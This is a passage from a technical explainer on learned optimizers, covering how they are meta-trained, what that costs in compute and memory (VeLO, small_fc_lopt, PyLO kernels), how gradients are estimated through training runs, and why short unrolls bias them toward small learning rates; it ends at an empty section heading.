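# Learned optimizers: what they cost to meta-train and how well they generalize

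## What a learned optimizer is and how it is trained

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a neural network's parameters during training. People designed nearly all the optimizers in use by hand. Adam, from 2014, is the standard one, and Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, still describe hand-designed rules such as Adam and the newer Muon as the dominant choice in practice. A learned optimizer is a rule that is itself trained, and it is usually a small neural network. To train it, researchers use it in many training runs, score the results, and adjust the rule based on the scores.

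That process can take a great deal of compute. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, used about 4,000 TPU-months to train a single optimizer, where a TPU-month is one Google accelerator chip used for one month. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes the limited adoption of learned optimizers partly to this compute requirement and partly to their frequent failure outside the conditions they were trained in. Forecasters of AI progress care about learned optimizers because they are a case of a search process producing a learner, and researchers can measure the compute the search used and test the learner on problems the search never included. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) finds the same relation between evolution and learning within a lifetime.

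### From gradient descent to Adam

Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. The gradient g gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. Gradient descent moves every parameter w a little way against its gradient:

w ← w − α·g

If w is 1, the gradient g is 2 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the new value of w is 0.8. The data and the network determine g. People choose α, and they designed the rule that makes the step proportional to the latest gradient only.

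Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave each parameter a short memory. Their rule keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small in the early steps. Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far. With hats for the corrected values, the update is:

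w ← w − α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Suppose the first gradient is 20 and the constants have their usual values, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Then m is 2, and dividing it by 0.1 gives 20. The other average, v, is 0.4, and dividing it by 0.001 gives 400, whose square root is 20. The ratio is 1, so the parameter moves by α. A first gradient of 0.02 would also move it by α, ignoring ε, the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by the same factor leaves Adam's steps unchanged because the factor cancels in the ratio.

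Kingma and Ba chose the two averages, the square root, the correction and the division, and they suggested defaults for all four constants: α = 0.001, β₁ and β₂ as above, and ε = 10⁻⁸. They had reasons for these choices, but their convergence analysis applies only to convex problems, which have a single valley. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so they relied on experiments to support using Adam there. If update rules are judged by experiment anyway, an automatic search can run the experiments.

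### Replacing the rule with a function

Metz and colleagues set up the search by rewriting gradient descent. The step α·g becomes a function U(g; α), with α as its one adjustable number. A learned optimizer swaps in a more flexible function:

w ← w − U(g, s; θ)

The state s holds whatever the rule carries from step to step, such as running averages of past gradients. The numbers in θ are the meta-parameters. Adam fits this template, with m, v and the step count as its state and four constants as θ. In a learned optimizer, U is usually a neural network and θ is its weights, so θ contains far more numbers, too many to set by hand.

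Finding θ takes two nested loops. The inner loop is the ordinary training of one network, for N steps, with θ held fixed. Researchers call a stretch of inner training that they run in order to score the optimizer an unroll: full if it goes to the end of training, truncated if it stops short. The score is the meta-loss. The outer loop, or meta-training, changes θ to lower the meta-loss, averaged over training problems drawn from a collection known as the task distribution:

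L(θ) = average, over tasks in the distribution, of the loss after N inner steps

Many researchers instead average the loss over the whole training run, which rewards fast early progress, and some use the loss on held-out data. Meta-training optimizes only for the chosen meta-loss, so this choice defines what counts as a good optimizer.

A case small enough to work by hand has one meta-parameter, the learning rate of plain gradient descent. Let each task be a quadratic bowl with loss ½·a·w², where the curvature a sets how steep the bowl is. The gradient is a·w, so every step multiplies w by (1 − α·a). The task distribution contains two bowls, with curvatures 1 and 4. Each inner run starts at w = 1 and lasts five steps, and the meta-loss is the average of the two final losses. The outer loop simply tries five learning rates:

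| Learning rate α | Final loss, curvature 1 | Final loss, curvature 4 | Meta-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1743 | 0.0121 | 0.0932 |
| 0.2 | 0.0537 | 0.0000 | 0.0268 |
| 0.3 | 0.0141 | 0.0000 | 0.0071 |
| 0.4 | 0.0030 | 0.0121 | 0.0076 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 2.0000 | 1.0002 |

A rate of 0.3 does best overall. A rate of 0.5 would be best for the shallow bowl alone, but it makes w in the steeper bowl bounce between 1 and −1 forever.

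On a bowl of curvature 20, the tuned rule multiplies w by 1 − 0.3 × 20 = −5 at each step. After five steps, w has gone from 1 to −3,125 and the loss from 10 to about 98 million. Gradient descent often fails this way; *Gradient descent revisited via an adaptive online learning rate* (2018) describes the loss jumping around and eventually diverging when the rate is too high. A rate of 0.05 would have reached the bottom of this bowl in one step, but neither training task favored so small a value.

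Adam would have reduced the loss in all three bowls. Their gradients differ only by a constant factor, which Adam cancels, so from the same start it follows the same path in each. Even with α at 0.3, five steps of Adam bring w to about −0.30 in every bowl, and the loss at curvature 20 falls from 10 to 0.9. So the form of the update rule can affect transfer as much as its tuning does. Real networks are harder to optimize than these bowls because their parameters interact and the curvature changes during training.

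### Three kinds of generalization

With learned optimizers, "generalization" can refer to the optimizer or to the network it trains, called the optimizee. *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. Optimizee generalization, the usual sense of the word, refers to the network's accuracy on unseen data. Optimizer generalization refers to how far the optimizer lowers the training loss on unseen tasks.

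An optimizer can overfit, which means that the networks it trains do well on the training data but badly on new data. Huang and colleagues found that their learned optimizers tended to do this on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, when they used the data augmentation (random distortion of the training images) that suited AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Stronger augmentation improved validation results. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting through meta-training, by adding a penalty to the meta-loss when inner runs end in sharply curved regions of the loss, which many researchers associate with poor accuracy on new data.

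Learned optimizers should be tested on larger models and longer runs separately from new tasks, because an optimizer can handle an unfamiliar dataset at small scale and still break down on a large network or late in training. Errors accumulate over long runs. As Huang and colleagues point out, a network's state at a late step reflects every earlier mistake in its updates, and meta-training on only short runs never corrects the optimizer's behavior at later steps. Moudgil and colleagues tested size and length in different experiments, using a language model about a million times larger than their meta-training tasks and an image model trained for 50,000 steps when meta-training had stopped at 2,000.

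The quadratic bowls show that an optimizer can pass one of these tests and fail another. At a learning rate of 0.3, running for fifty steps instead of five does no harm at curvatures 1 and 4, since w keeps shrinking, while at curvature 20 each step multiplies the loss by 25. Meta-generalization refers to performance under any conditions absent from meta-training, including new tasks, sizes and run lengths, so a claim that an optimizer "generalizes" means little unless the reader knows which of these its makers tested.

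### Why one optimizer must serve many tasks

The toy search used ten inner runs to choose one number. Real meta-training trains networks many thousands of times, so it normally makes no sense to use it for a single problem, which would be solved repeatedly along the way. Metz and colleagues note that meta-training on one task yields an extremely good optimizer for that task, but takes more compute than most applications could ever justify. They instead spread the compute over a large distribution of tasks, hoping that the resulting optimizer would work on new ones.

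If meta-training takes C GPU-hours and the optimizer saves s GPU-hours on each later run, it breaks even after C/s runs. Suppose meta-training takes 10,000 GPU-hours, an ordinary run takes 100, and the learned optimizer finishes the same job in 80. Break-even then comes after 500 runs. If the optimizer works on only half the problems people give it, break-even takes at least 1,000 runs, and more when the compute used by failed runs is included. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, add that only runs on new tasks count toward break-even, because meta-training has already found good solutions to the old ones. Whether a learned optimizer saves compute overall therefore depends on its meta-generalization.

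Whether meta-training saves compute also depends on the alternative, since hand-designed optimizers need compute for tuning. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), a 17-run search for good AdamW settings on one vision model took 7.52 GPU-hours of training updates, while meta-training the learned optimizer took 0.87 GPU-hours. Meta-training could therefore save compute even if the learned optimizer is used on only one task, provided it performs as well as the tuned optimizer would.

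### Origins

Researchers were training learning rules by 1990. *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, a technical report from that year by Yoshua and Samy Bengio, treated the rule for changing a synapse's strength as a function with adjustable parameters. Many neurons shared the function, which used only information local to the synapse. Either gradient descent or a genetic algorithm could set its parameters. *Generalization of a Parametric Learning Rule* (Bengio, Bengio and colleagues, 1993) named simulated annealing, a form of random search, as another option.

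Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, measured how much the variety of tasks matters. He wrote the change in a connection's weight as a formula with ten coefficients and an overall scale, all encoded in 35 bits. The formula could use the input, the output, the correct answer, the current weight and their pairwise products. A genetic algorithm evolved populations of 40 such rules for 1,000 generations. It scored each rule by how well it trained new single-layer networks on 20 small classification tasks, with 50% representing chance.

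Over ten runs of the algorithm, the best rules averaged 92.3%. Two runs found the delta rule, the textbook method for networks of this type, and the better version scored 98.0%. Chalmers acknowledged that he had chosen a family of formulas that included the delta rule. He then varied the number of tasks. Rules that evolved on a single task scored 89.7% on that task and 53% on ten new ones, barely above chance. With about ten tasks, the gap between old and new tasks nearly closed, and with 20, the rules scored 91.9% on new tasks. These were tiny problems, all solvable by a single-layer network, and training on ten modern problems would produce much weaker generalization.

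Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) brought the idea back to prominence in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. Their optimizer was an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next, with two layers of 20 units. It used the same weights for every parameter of the network being trained but kept a separate memory for each, so the optimizer could stay small however large that network was. They trained the LSTM on runs of 100 steps, using backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, through 20 steps at a time. Their meta-loss was the sum of the losses at all steps, because the final loss alone would have given a training signal only from the last step.

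They cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no algorithm for combinatorial optimization beats random search on average over all possible problems, and concluded that any gain must come from specializing in some class of problems. On random ten-dimensional quadratics, and on a small network that classified handwritten digits, the LSTM beat Adam and three other hand-designed optimizers, each with a tuned learning rate. On the digits, it kept its lead when they extended the run to 200 steps, and also when they doubled the network's hidden units or added a second hidden layer. But it could no longer train the network well when they changed the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, from a smooth sigmoid to a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

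Doubling the run length is also a mild test. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska et al., 2017) reported that the recurrent optimizers of the time failed on new problems and, over many steps, stopped making progress even on the problems they were meta-trained on. They also needed too much memory and computation to use on larger networks. In response, Wichrowska and colleagues changed the optimizer's architecture and trained it on a more varied set of problems.

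## How the update rule is built and what it costs to run

Researchers apply the same small network to every parameter separately, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did with their LSTM, so that a learned optimizer can work on models of different sizes. A network with one input and one output for each of a million parameters would fit only models with exactly a million parameters, and a single layer connecting those inputs to those outputs would need a trillion weights. But the small network has to run once per parameter at every training step, so any computation inside it is multiplied by millions or billions.

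### One update from start to finish

*Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simple update rule called small_fc_lopt. It is a feedforward network that retains nothing between steps, so running averages carry information from earlier steps, as in Adam.

When a new gradient arrives, the optimizer first updates its running averages. It keeps three averages of the gradient, which discount older gradients at different rates, and one of the squared gradient. It also keeps row and column averages of the squared gradient, an idea from Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer that saves memory. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, one set of row and column averages requires storing 2,000 numbers, instead of the million needed for an average of every entry.

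The optimizer uses the averages to compute 39 input features for each parameter. They include the parameter's value, its gradient, the averages themselves and ratios such as Adam's m/√v. Eleven features encode the step number t as tanh(t/x), with x ranging from 1 to 100,000, so the network can behave differently early and late in training. At step 1,000, for example, the feature is 1 for x = 10 and 0.01 for x = 100,000.

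The optimizer then divides every feature except the time features by its root mean square over the weight tensor (one of the model's parameter arrays, such as a layer's weight matrix). If a tensor has four gradients, 3, 0, 0 and 4, their root mean square is 2.5 and the rescaled values are 1.2, 0, 0 and 1.6. Multiplying all four gradients by 1,000 would give the same rescaled values, so the rule, like Adam, is unaffected by the scale of the loss.

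Finally, the features pass through two hidden layers of four units each. The network outputs a direction d and a magnitude m, and the parameter changes by:

w ← w − 0.001·d·exp(0.001·m)

With d = 2 and m = 700, the parameter falls by about 0.004. The exponential is always positive, so only the sign of d determines which way the parameter moves. A network that copied the m/√v feature into d would take steps much like Adam's, so meta-training starts with the ingredients of a good optimizer. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), which describes an earlier learned optimizer, notes that inputs borrowed from hand-designed methods had improved performance in previous work.

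The whole rule has 197 meta-parameters: 190 weights and biases, and seven decay rates for the averages.

### Why the network must be tiny

Even this network takes 180 multiplications per parameter. Training a fully connected layer takes about three multiplications per weight for each example, so one optimizer step involves as much arithmetic as training on 60 examples. The relative overhead is lower in convolutional networks and transformers, which use each weight many times per example.

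The optimizer's running time also does not depend on the batch size, the number of examples per step. Metz and colleagues timed small_fc_lopt on a transformer with 43 million parameters, using one TPU chip. With 16 sequences of 256 tokens per batch, it added 41.2 milliseconds to a step of plain gradient descent, making the step 45% longer. With two sequences of 512 tokens, it added the same 41.2 milliseconds, but this made the step 139% longer because the rest of the step took less time. The increase was 13% on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 128 images per batch.

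They also varied the width of the hidden layers from 2 to 256 units. Even a very narrow network beat NAdamW, an Adam variant for which they had tried 1,000 settings on each task. Wider networks did better, but with diminishing returns, and they are slower to run. In timings from the VeLO project, Metz and colleagues found that going from 4 to 128 hidden units raised the time per parameter from 1.6 to 31 nanoseconds.

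small_fc_lopt needed fewer steps than the hand-designed optimizers on both meta-training tasks. It also took less time on a convolutional network, but NAdamW was faster on a small fully connected network, where running small_fc_lopt took up a large share of each step.

### Adding levels

A four-unit network can do well on one task, but the VeLO team found that it lacked the capacity to do well on many. One way to add capacity is to use a larger network that runs less often. A model with 100 million parameters may have only a few hundred weight tensors, so a network that runs once per tensor can be thousands of times larger than one that runs once per parameter without using most of the compute.

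Wichrowska and colleagues had used this idea in 2017, with three levels of recurrent networks: a small one for each parameter, a medium-sized one for each tensor, and a global one for the whole model. Each tensor's network took in the average state of its parameter networks and returned a signal that shifted their behavior. The global network took in the average over all parameters and sent its output to both lower levels. Information about one weight could therefore influence the update of another, which is impossible when the rule treats every parameter in isolation.

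*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* kept a recurrent network for each tensor but replaced the one for each parameter with a feedforward network. On the small fully connected task in *Practical tradeoffs*, a step of this optimizer still took more than five times as long as a hand-designed optimizer's. *Practical tradeoffs* also tested an alternative that needs less computation, which keeps Adam's formula and uses a 32-unit LSTM per tensor to set its learning rate and other constants during training. Almost all the learned computation then happens once per tensor, but the optimizer can only change Adam's settings, not learn a different update rule.

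VeLO has two levels. A 512-unit LSTM runs for each weight tensor, and a network with two hidden layers of four units runs for each parameter. In earlier hierarchical designs, the per-tensor network passed its results to the per-parameter network as extra inputs. Metz and colleagues argued that extra inputs slow down the network that runs most often, and that a network that small has little capacity to use them. In VeLO, the LSTM instead produces the small network's weights. This gives each tensor its own update rule, which can change at every step, while the computation per parameter stays the same.

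The LSTM sets the small network's weights by mixing complete weight sets learned during meta-training. It outputs the proportions of the mix, along with a number that scales the step for the whole tensor. VeLO then multiplies the step by the tensor's norm, a measure of the overall size of its weights, so a tensor with weights ten times larger gets steps ten times larger.

The LSTM's inputs include summary statistics of the tensor's gradients and several features that track whether the training loss is falling, flat or rising. The LSTMs for different tensors exchange information through a maximum taken over all tensors. Another group of inputs encodes the fraction of training completed, so VeLO can adjust its behavior near the end of a run, for example by making smaller updates. To track progress, small_fc_lopt uses only the number of steps so far. As Rezk and colleagues point out, VeLO's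 users must specify the total number of steps before training starts.

VeLO makes heavy use of its ability to control each tensor separately. Metz and colleagues observed step sizes that differed between tensors by as much as six orders of magnitude, which they did not see with any hand-designed optimizer they examined. They also meta-trained six optimizer designs on the same mixture of small image tasks. The three designs with a network per tensor reached a lower meta-loss than the three without one, and VeLO's design reached the lowest. This supports the claim about capacity, but only on tasks the optimizers had trained on.

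### Reading the gradients of individual examples

All these designs take in a gradient that has already been averaged over the batch, which discards how the gradient varies between examples. If two examples give a parameter gradients of +1 and −1, the average is 0, the same as if both had given 0. Adam's average of squares does not recover the difference, because Adam squares the gradient after averaging it. The variation between examples carries information about the curvature of the loss, which helps determine how large a step is safe.

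*GradMetaNet* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2025) proved that a network given only the average gradient cannot compute some useful functions, including approximations to natural gradient descent, a curvature-aware method. Its network instead takes the set of gradients from individual examples as input. Storing each gradient in full would take far too much memory, but for a single example, the gradient of a fully connected layer is the product of two vectors: the layer's inputs and the error signal at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore needs 2,000 numbers per example instead of a million, and ordinary training already computes both vectors.

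Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, does not change what a network computes, so it should not change how the network learns. A rule applied identically to each parameter meets this requirement automatically, but a rule that combines information across neurons may not, so Gelberg and colleagues had to restrict their architecture to layers that meet it.

As an optimizer, GradMetaNet supplies additional inputs to an existing update network. The comparison below gives the number of steps Adam needed to reach its best test loss, divided by the number each learned optimizer needed to match it:

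| Task | Per-parameter network alone | With GradMetaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 1.27 | 1.44 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2.32 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 (same, more classes) | 1.79 | 3.15 |
| LM1B (language modeling) | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The gains are large on the two photograph datasets and modest on the others. They are measured in steps, not time, and processing many gradients takes more computation than processing one. The implementation supports only fully connected networks and transformers. In a transformer, every token contributes its own pair of vectors, so the compact form loses much of its advantage on long sequences.

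### Time per step

For VeLO, Metz and colleagues measured step times on a TPU and fitted a straight line to them. With p as the number of parameters and time in seconds:

VeLO: 4.37 × 10⁻⁴ + 1.58 × 10⁻⁹ · p

Adam: 1.89 × 10⁻⁴ + 8.2 × 10⁻¹¹ · p

The constant covers work that does not grow with the parameter count, including VeLO's LSTM. Enlarging the LSTM from 128 to 4,096 units raised the constant from 0.4 to 1.2 milliseconds and left the cost per parameter almost unchanged, as the two-level design intends. The formulas give these times for the optimizer alone:

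| Parameters on the chip | VeLO | Adam | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.60 ms | 0.20 ms | 3 |
| 1 million | 2.0 ms | 0.27 ms | 7 |
| 100 million | 158 ms | 8.4 ms | 19 |
| 1 billion | 1,580 ms | 82 ms | 19 |

How much a nineteenfold difference matters depends on how long the rest of the training step takes. Metz and colleagues estimated the effect for PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM was trained on 6,144 chips in two groups of 3,072, and each group split the parameters among its chips, so each chip held about 176 million. VeLO would need about 0.3 seconds to update that many parameters. A PaLM training step took 17.6 seconds, so VeLO would add roughly 2%.

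This projection combines an optimizer time from one generation of TPU with a training step from the next, and it assumes that the optimizer's work is divided among all 3,072 chips. PaLM's training split the model itself only 12 ways. If each chip updated a twelfth of the model, or 45 billion parameters, the optimizer would take 71 seconds by the same formula, four times as long as the training step.

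Such duplicated work was common. Metz and colleagues reported overheads ranging from minimal to twice the computation of training, and attributed most of the bad cases to inefficient implementations. Much of the software they used for training on several chips stored every parameter on every chip and repeated the whole optimizer step on each. Larger models also tended to have smaller batches, so the optimizer took up a larger share of the computation in each training step.

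### Memory and faster kernels

Plain gradient descent stores nothing between steps, and Adam stores two numbers per parameter. small_fc_lopt and VeLO each store four, plus the much smaller row and column averages. At four bytes per number, a model with 913 million parameters needs about 7 GB for Adam's state and 15 GB for VeLO's. The LSTM that Andrychowicz and colleagues used stores 80 numbers per parameter, so it would need about 290 GB for the same model. Replacing recurrent networks with running averages was therefore essential for using learned optimizers on large models.

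Some of the remaining memory may be unnecessary. In *Practical tradeoffs*, Metz and colleagues found that row and column averages performed poorly alone, but that with a few gradient averages added, they performed as well as designs that stored a full average of squares.

Temporary storage can be a bigger problem than the state. A straightforward implementation stores the features for every parameter in a tensor before running the small network. The largest tensor in a 913-million-parameter language model, the table of word vectors, has about 103 million entries. At 39 four-byte features per entry, this table would need 16 GB of temporary storage. Moving all this data to and from the GPU's main memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

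In *PyLO*, Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025) removed this temporary table by computing the features twice, which is faster than storing them. PyLO is a library that brings VeLO and small_fc_lopt to PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning framework. Its speed comes from two custom kernels, or GPU programs. The first computes the features in the processor's fastest memory, adds up their squares for the rescaling, and discards them. The second computes the features again, rescales them, runs the small network and updates the parameter.

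They timed training steps on a single A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. All times are in milliseconds, and "unfused" refers to the ordinary PyTorch version:

| | Vision transformer, 87M | Language model, 356M | Language model, 913M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward pass | 56 | 590 | 1,339 |
| Adam variant (AdamW) | 5 | 20 | 48 |
| VeLO, unfused | 589 | 2,387 | out of memory |
| VeLO, PyLO kernels | 113 | 284 | 443 |
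| small_fc_lopt, unfused | 757 | 2,872 | out of memory |
| small_fc_lopt, PyLO kernels | 100 | 319 | 682 |

The kernels reduced the optimizer's time by 81% to 89% and made it possible to train the largest model on one GPU. The original implementation, written in Google's JAX framework, took about twice as long and ran out of memory at that model size. In that comparison, small_fc_lopt had 32 hidden units instead of the original four, which may explain why it can be slower than VeLO despite its simpler design.

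Learned optimizers remain much slower than Adam. Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2026) estimate the gap at 5 to 10 times in conference slides, but the timings in their paper show a wider one. With the new kernels, VeLO's step took 9 times as long as AdamW's on the 913-million-parameter model and 47 times as long on a vision transformer with 22 million parameters.

The total time matters more to users. On the largest model, a complete training step took 28% longer with VeLO than with AdamW, so VeLO would have to finish in at least 22% fewer steps to save time. On the 87-million-parameter vision transformer, with 32 images per batch, a step took 2.8 times as long, so VeLO would need 64% fewer steps. The required reduction is smaller with larger batches.

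Dividing the optimizer step among GPUs also reduces the overhead, as the PaLM calculation assumed. Janson and colleagues tested this on a language model with 125 million parameters, using four H100 GPUs. When every GPU repeated the full optimizer step, training steps took 28% longer with VeLO than with Adam, and 37% longer with small_fc_lopt. When each GPU handled a quarter of the optimizer step, the overhead fell to 13% for VeLO and 9% for small_fc_lopt.

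### Architecture and transfer

A more capable design does not necessarily transfer better to new tasks. In *Practical tradeoffs*, Metz and colleagues meta-trained several kinds of learned optimizer on a single task, either a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST or a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and tested them on other tasks. Transfer was generally poor and depended more on the details of meta-training than on the architecture. Even optimizers of the same design gave widely different results when their random starting weights differed.

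Early in meta-training on Fashion-MNIST, small_fc_lopt improved on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and beat the hand-designed optimizers on both. With more meta-training, it kept improving on Fashion-MNIST but got worse on CIFAR-10. Tuning a hand-designed optimizer can have the same effect. When Metz and colleagues searched for NAdamW settings on Fashion-MNIST, longer searches eventually hurt performance on two of the four other tasks.

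## How the outer loop finds its weights and why that is expensive

In the quadratic-bowl example, the outer loop could simply try five learning rates because it had only one number to set. small_fc_lopt has 197 meta-parameters, and trying just two values of each in every combination would take 2¹⁹⁷ rounds of training. Researchers instead estimate the gradient of the meta-loss with respect to the meta-parameters and step against it, as in ordinary training. Every estimate requires inner training, so the total cost is a product of four factors:

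meta-training cost = outer updates × problems per update × inner steps per problem × cost per inner step

Suppose meta-training takes 100,000 outer updates, each using 8 problems. If every problem runs for a full 2,000 steps, the total is 1.6 billion inner steps. If the outer loop instead updates the optimizer after every 50 steps, the total is 40 million. At one millisecond per inner step on a single chip, the full unrolls would take 18.5 days and the truncated ones 11 hours.

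Researchers can reduce the computation per inner step by meta-training on tiny networks, but the optimizer must then generalize to networks larger than those it was trained on. Using fewer problems makes the gradient estimate noisier, and using shorter unrolls can bias it. The amount of noise and bias depends on the method used to estimate the gradient.

### Backpropagation through a training run

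If every inner step is differentiable, backpropagation can in principle compute the outer gradient exactly. A change in θ alters the first update, which alters the weights and therefore the second update, and so on to the end of the run. At each step, the chain rule multiplies the effect by a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. For a run of 2,000 steps, the outer gradient therefore contains products of up to 2,000 matrices.

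For gradient descent on a bowl with curvature a, the Jacobian is just the number 1 − α·a. Starting from w = 1, the derivative of the loss after N steps with respect to the learning rate is:

dL/dα = −a²·N·(1 − α·a)²ᴺ⁻¹

With a = 4 and N = 50, a learning rate of 0.4 multiplies w by −0.6 at each step, and the derivative is about 9 × 10⁻²⁰. A learning rate of 0.6 multiplies w by −1.4, and the derivative is about 2 × 10¹⁷. An outer loop that followed these gradients would barely change a learning rate of 0.4 and would take far too large a step from 0.6. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) derived the same kind of product for general losses in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* and observed exponential growth of the outer gradient in various settings.

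The gradient can also be useless when training converges. Metz and colleagues studied the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has a valley at w = 0 and a deeper one near w = 3.6. They varied the momentum, but plain gradient descent has the same problem. Starting from w = −1.2, a learning rate of 0.043 moves w to 1.64, just short of the hilltop between the valleys, and w slides back to 0, where the loss is 0. A learning rate of 0.044 moves w to 1.70, just past the hilltop, and w settles in the deeper valley at a loss of −3.12. The final loss after 30 steps therefore drops sharply between these two learning rates but is almost flat on either side. Backpropagation at 0.043 gives a gradient near zero, which doesn't reveal that a slightly higher rate would do much better.

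Neural networks can be just as sensitive. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam, using learning rates from 0.1469 to 0.1484 and keeping all randomness fixed. The runs began almost identically and ended with very different weights. These rates are about 150 times Adam's default, so some instability is unsurprising.

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested a learned optimizer on small networks that classified handwritten digits. As the unroll grew longer, the meta-loss became jagged, and the variance of its gradient grew exponentially at some values of the meta-parameters. They had picked an especially unstable case from ten candidates, and many random directions gave a smooth meta-loss. But they note that optimization generally moves toward unstable regions, so an outer loop that starts in a smooth region may not stay there.

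Exact gradients through a whole training run are still possible in some settings. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduces REPLAY, a more efficient way to compute them. REPLAY still takes considerably more compute than training the model once, and it requires a training procedure whose outcome varies smoothly with the settings being tuned.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the outer gradient without backpropagating through the run. The outer loop draws random noise ε, trains one network with meta-parameters θ + ε and another with θ − ε, and compares their losses. With σ as the standard deviation of the noise, the estimate is:

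ĝ = average over pairs of ε · [L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)] / (2σ²)

In the two-valley example, suppose the current learning rate is 0.043, with σ = 0.001 and a draw of ε = 0.001. The paired runs use learning rates of 0.044 and 0.042 and end with losses of −3.12 and 0. The gradient estimate is 0.001 × (−3.12) / 0.000002 = −1,560, so the outer loop raises the learning rate, toward the deeper valley.

On average, ES gives the gradient of a smoothed meta-loss, whose value at each θ is the mean of the original meta-loss over nearby values of θ. Smoothing turns the cliff into a slope. A larger σ smooths out more of the jaggedness, but also more of the detail the outer loop could have used.

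ES estimates are noisy because each pair of runs measures the slope in only one random direction. If the meta-loss is linear near θ, one pair's estimate has a total variance of (d + 1)·|g|², where d is the number of meta-parameters and |g| is the length of the true gradient. With 197 meta-parameters, it takes 198 pairs to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient. At 2,000 steps per run, those 396 runs take 792,000 inner steps for one outer update. An outer loop can use fewer pairs per update and average out the errors over many small updates, but it then needs more of them. Since the variance grows with d, a larger learned optimizer is harder to meta-train as well as slower to run.

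Sharing randomness within a pair of runs reduces the noise. For VeLO, Metz and colleagues gave both runs the same initial weights and batches of data, so only the change in θ could make their losses differ.

Backpropagation is far less noisy than ES where the meta-loss is smooth. In the 2018 experiments, the variance of the backpropagation estimate started about five orders of magnitude below that of ES and ended about twenty orders of magnitude above it. Metz and colleagues therefore combined the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, which let them meta-train on runs of 10,000 steps. The resulting optimizer beat tuned hand-designed optimizers in both test loss and running time on the kind of small convolutional network used in meta-training.

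### Why short unrolls favor small steps

Truncation allows many outer updates per inner run, but it favors whatever lowers the loss soonest. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren et al., 2018) explains the problem using a noisy quadratic loss. Gradient noise makes the weights jitter in steep directions, and lowering the learning rate reduces the jitter almost immediately. The lower rate also slows progress in shallow directions, but the effect of that slowdown on the loss appears only much later.

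A two-parameter version shows the size of the effect. One direction has curvature 1, and its minimum moves randomly at each step with variance 1. The other has curvature 0.01 and no noise, and starts at a distance of 10 from its minimum. Each direction contributes 0.5 to the starting loss. The table gives the expected loss, leaving out the part due to noise that no optimizer can remove:

| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 300 steps |
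|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1 for 290 steps, then 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The best schedule for 300 steps looks poor after 10 steps, so an outer loop that scored only 10-step unrolls would choose the low rate from the start.

Wu and colleagues showed that this conflict arises only when there is both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, or with equal curvature and noise in every direction, the schedule that is best for the next step is also best for the whole run. Neural network training usually has noise and uneven curvature. In their experiments on standard image datasets, meta-optimization with a horizon of 100 steps produced learning rates that were multiple orders of magnitude too small.

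Dividing a long run into many segments does not remove the bias. Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate this way on a small digit classifier, starting from the near-optimal value of 0.001. The best rate was higher for segments early in training and slightly lower for segments late in training. With short segments, the combined effect was that the outer loop reduced the learning rate, which made the meta-loss worse. Segments of 1,000 steps or more gave better results.

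*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) shows why the derivatives of iterative algorithms can improve when differentiation skips the early iterations. This makes sense for an algorithm that converges to the same solution from any starting point, since its early steps don't affect the answer, but in neural network training the early steps often do affect the result.

Wu and colleagues expected that optimizers meta-trained on short horizons would probably fail on much longer runs unless something corrected the bias. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* offers a partial counterexample. Its optimizer was meta-trained on stretches of only 160 steps, and its network controls only the step size and the weights on averages of past gradients. After 250,000 steps on a small BERT language model, it reached a validation loss of 3.54, against 3.74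 for Adam. On a small GPT model, Adam did slightly better, with 4.185 against 4.199. Adam used its default settings with no learning-rate schedule, so these results show that the learned optimizer stays stable over long runs, but not that it beats a well-tuned alternative.

### Removing the bias with persistent noise

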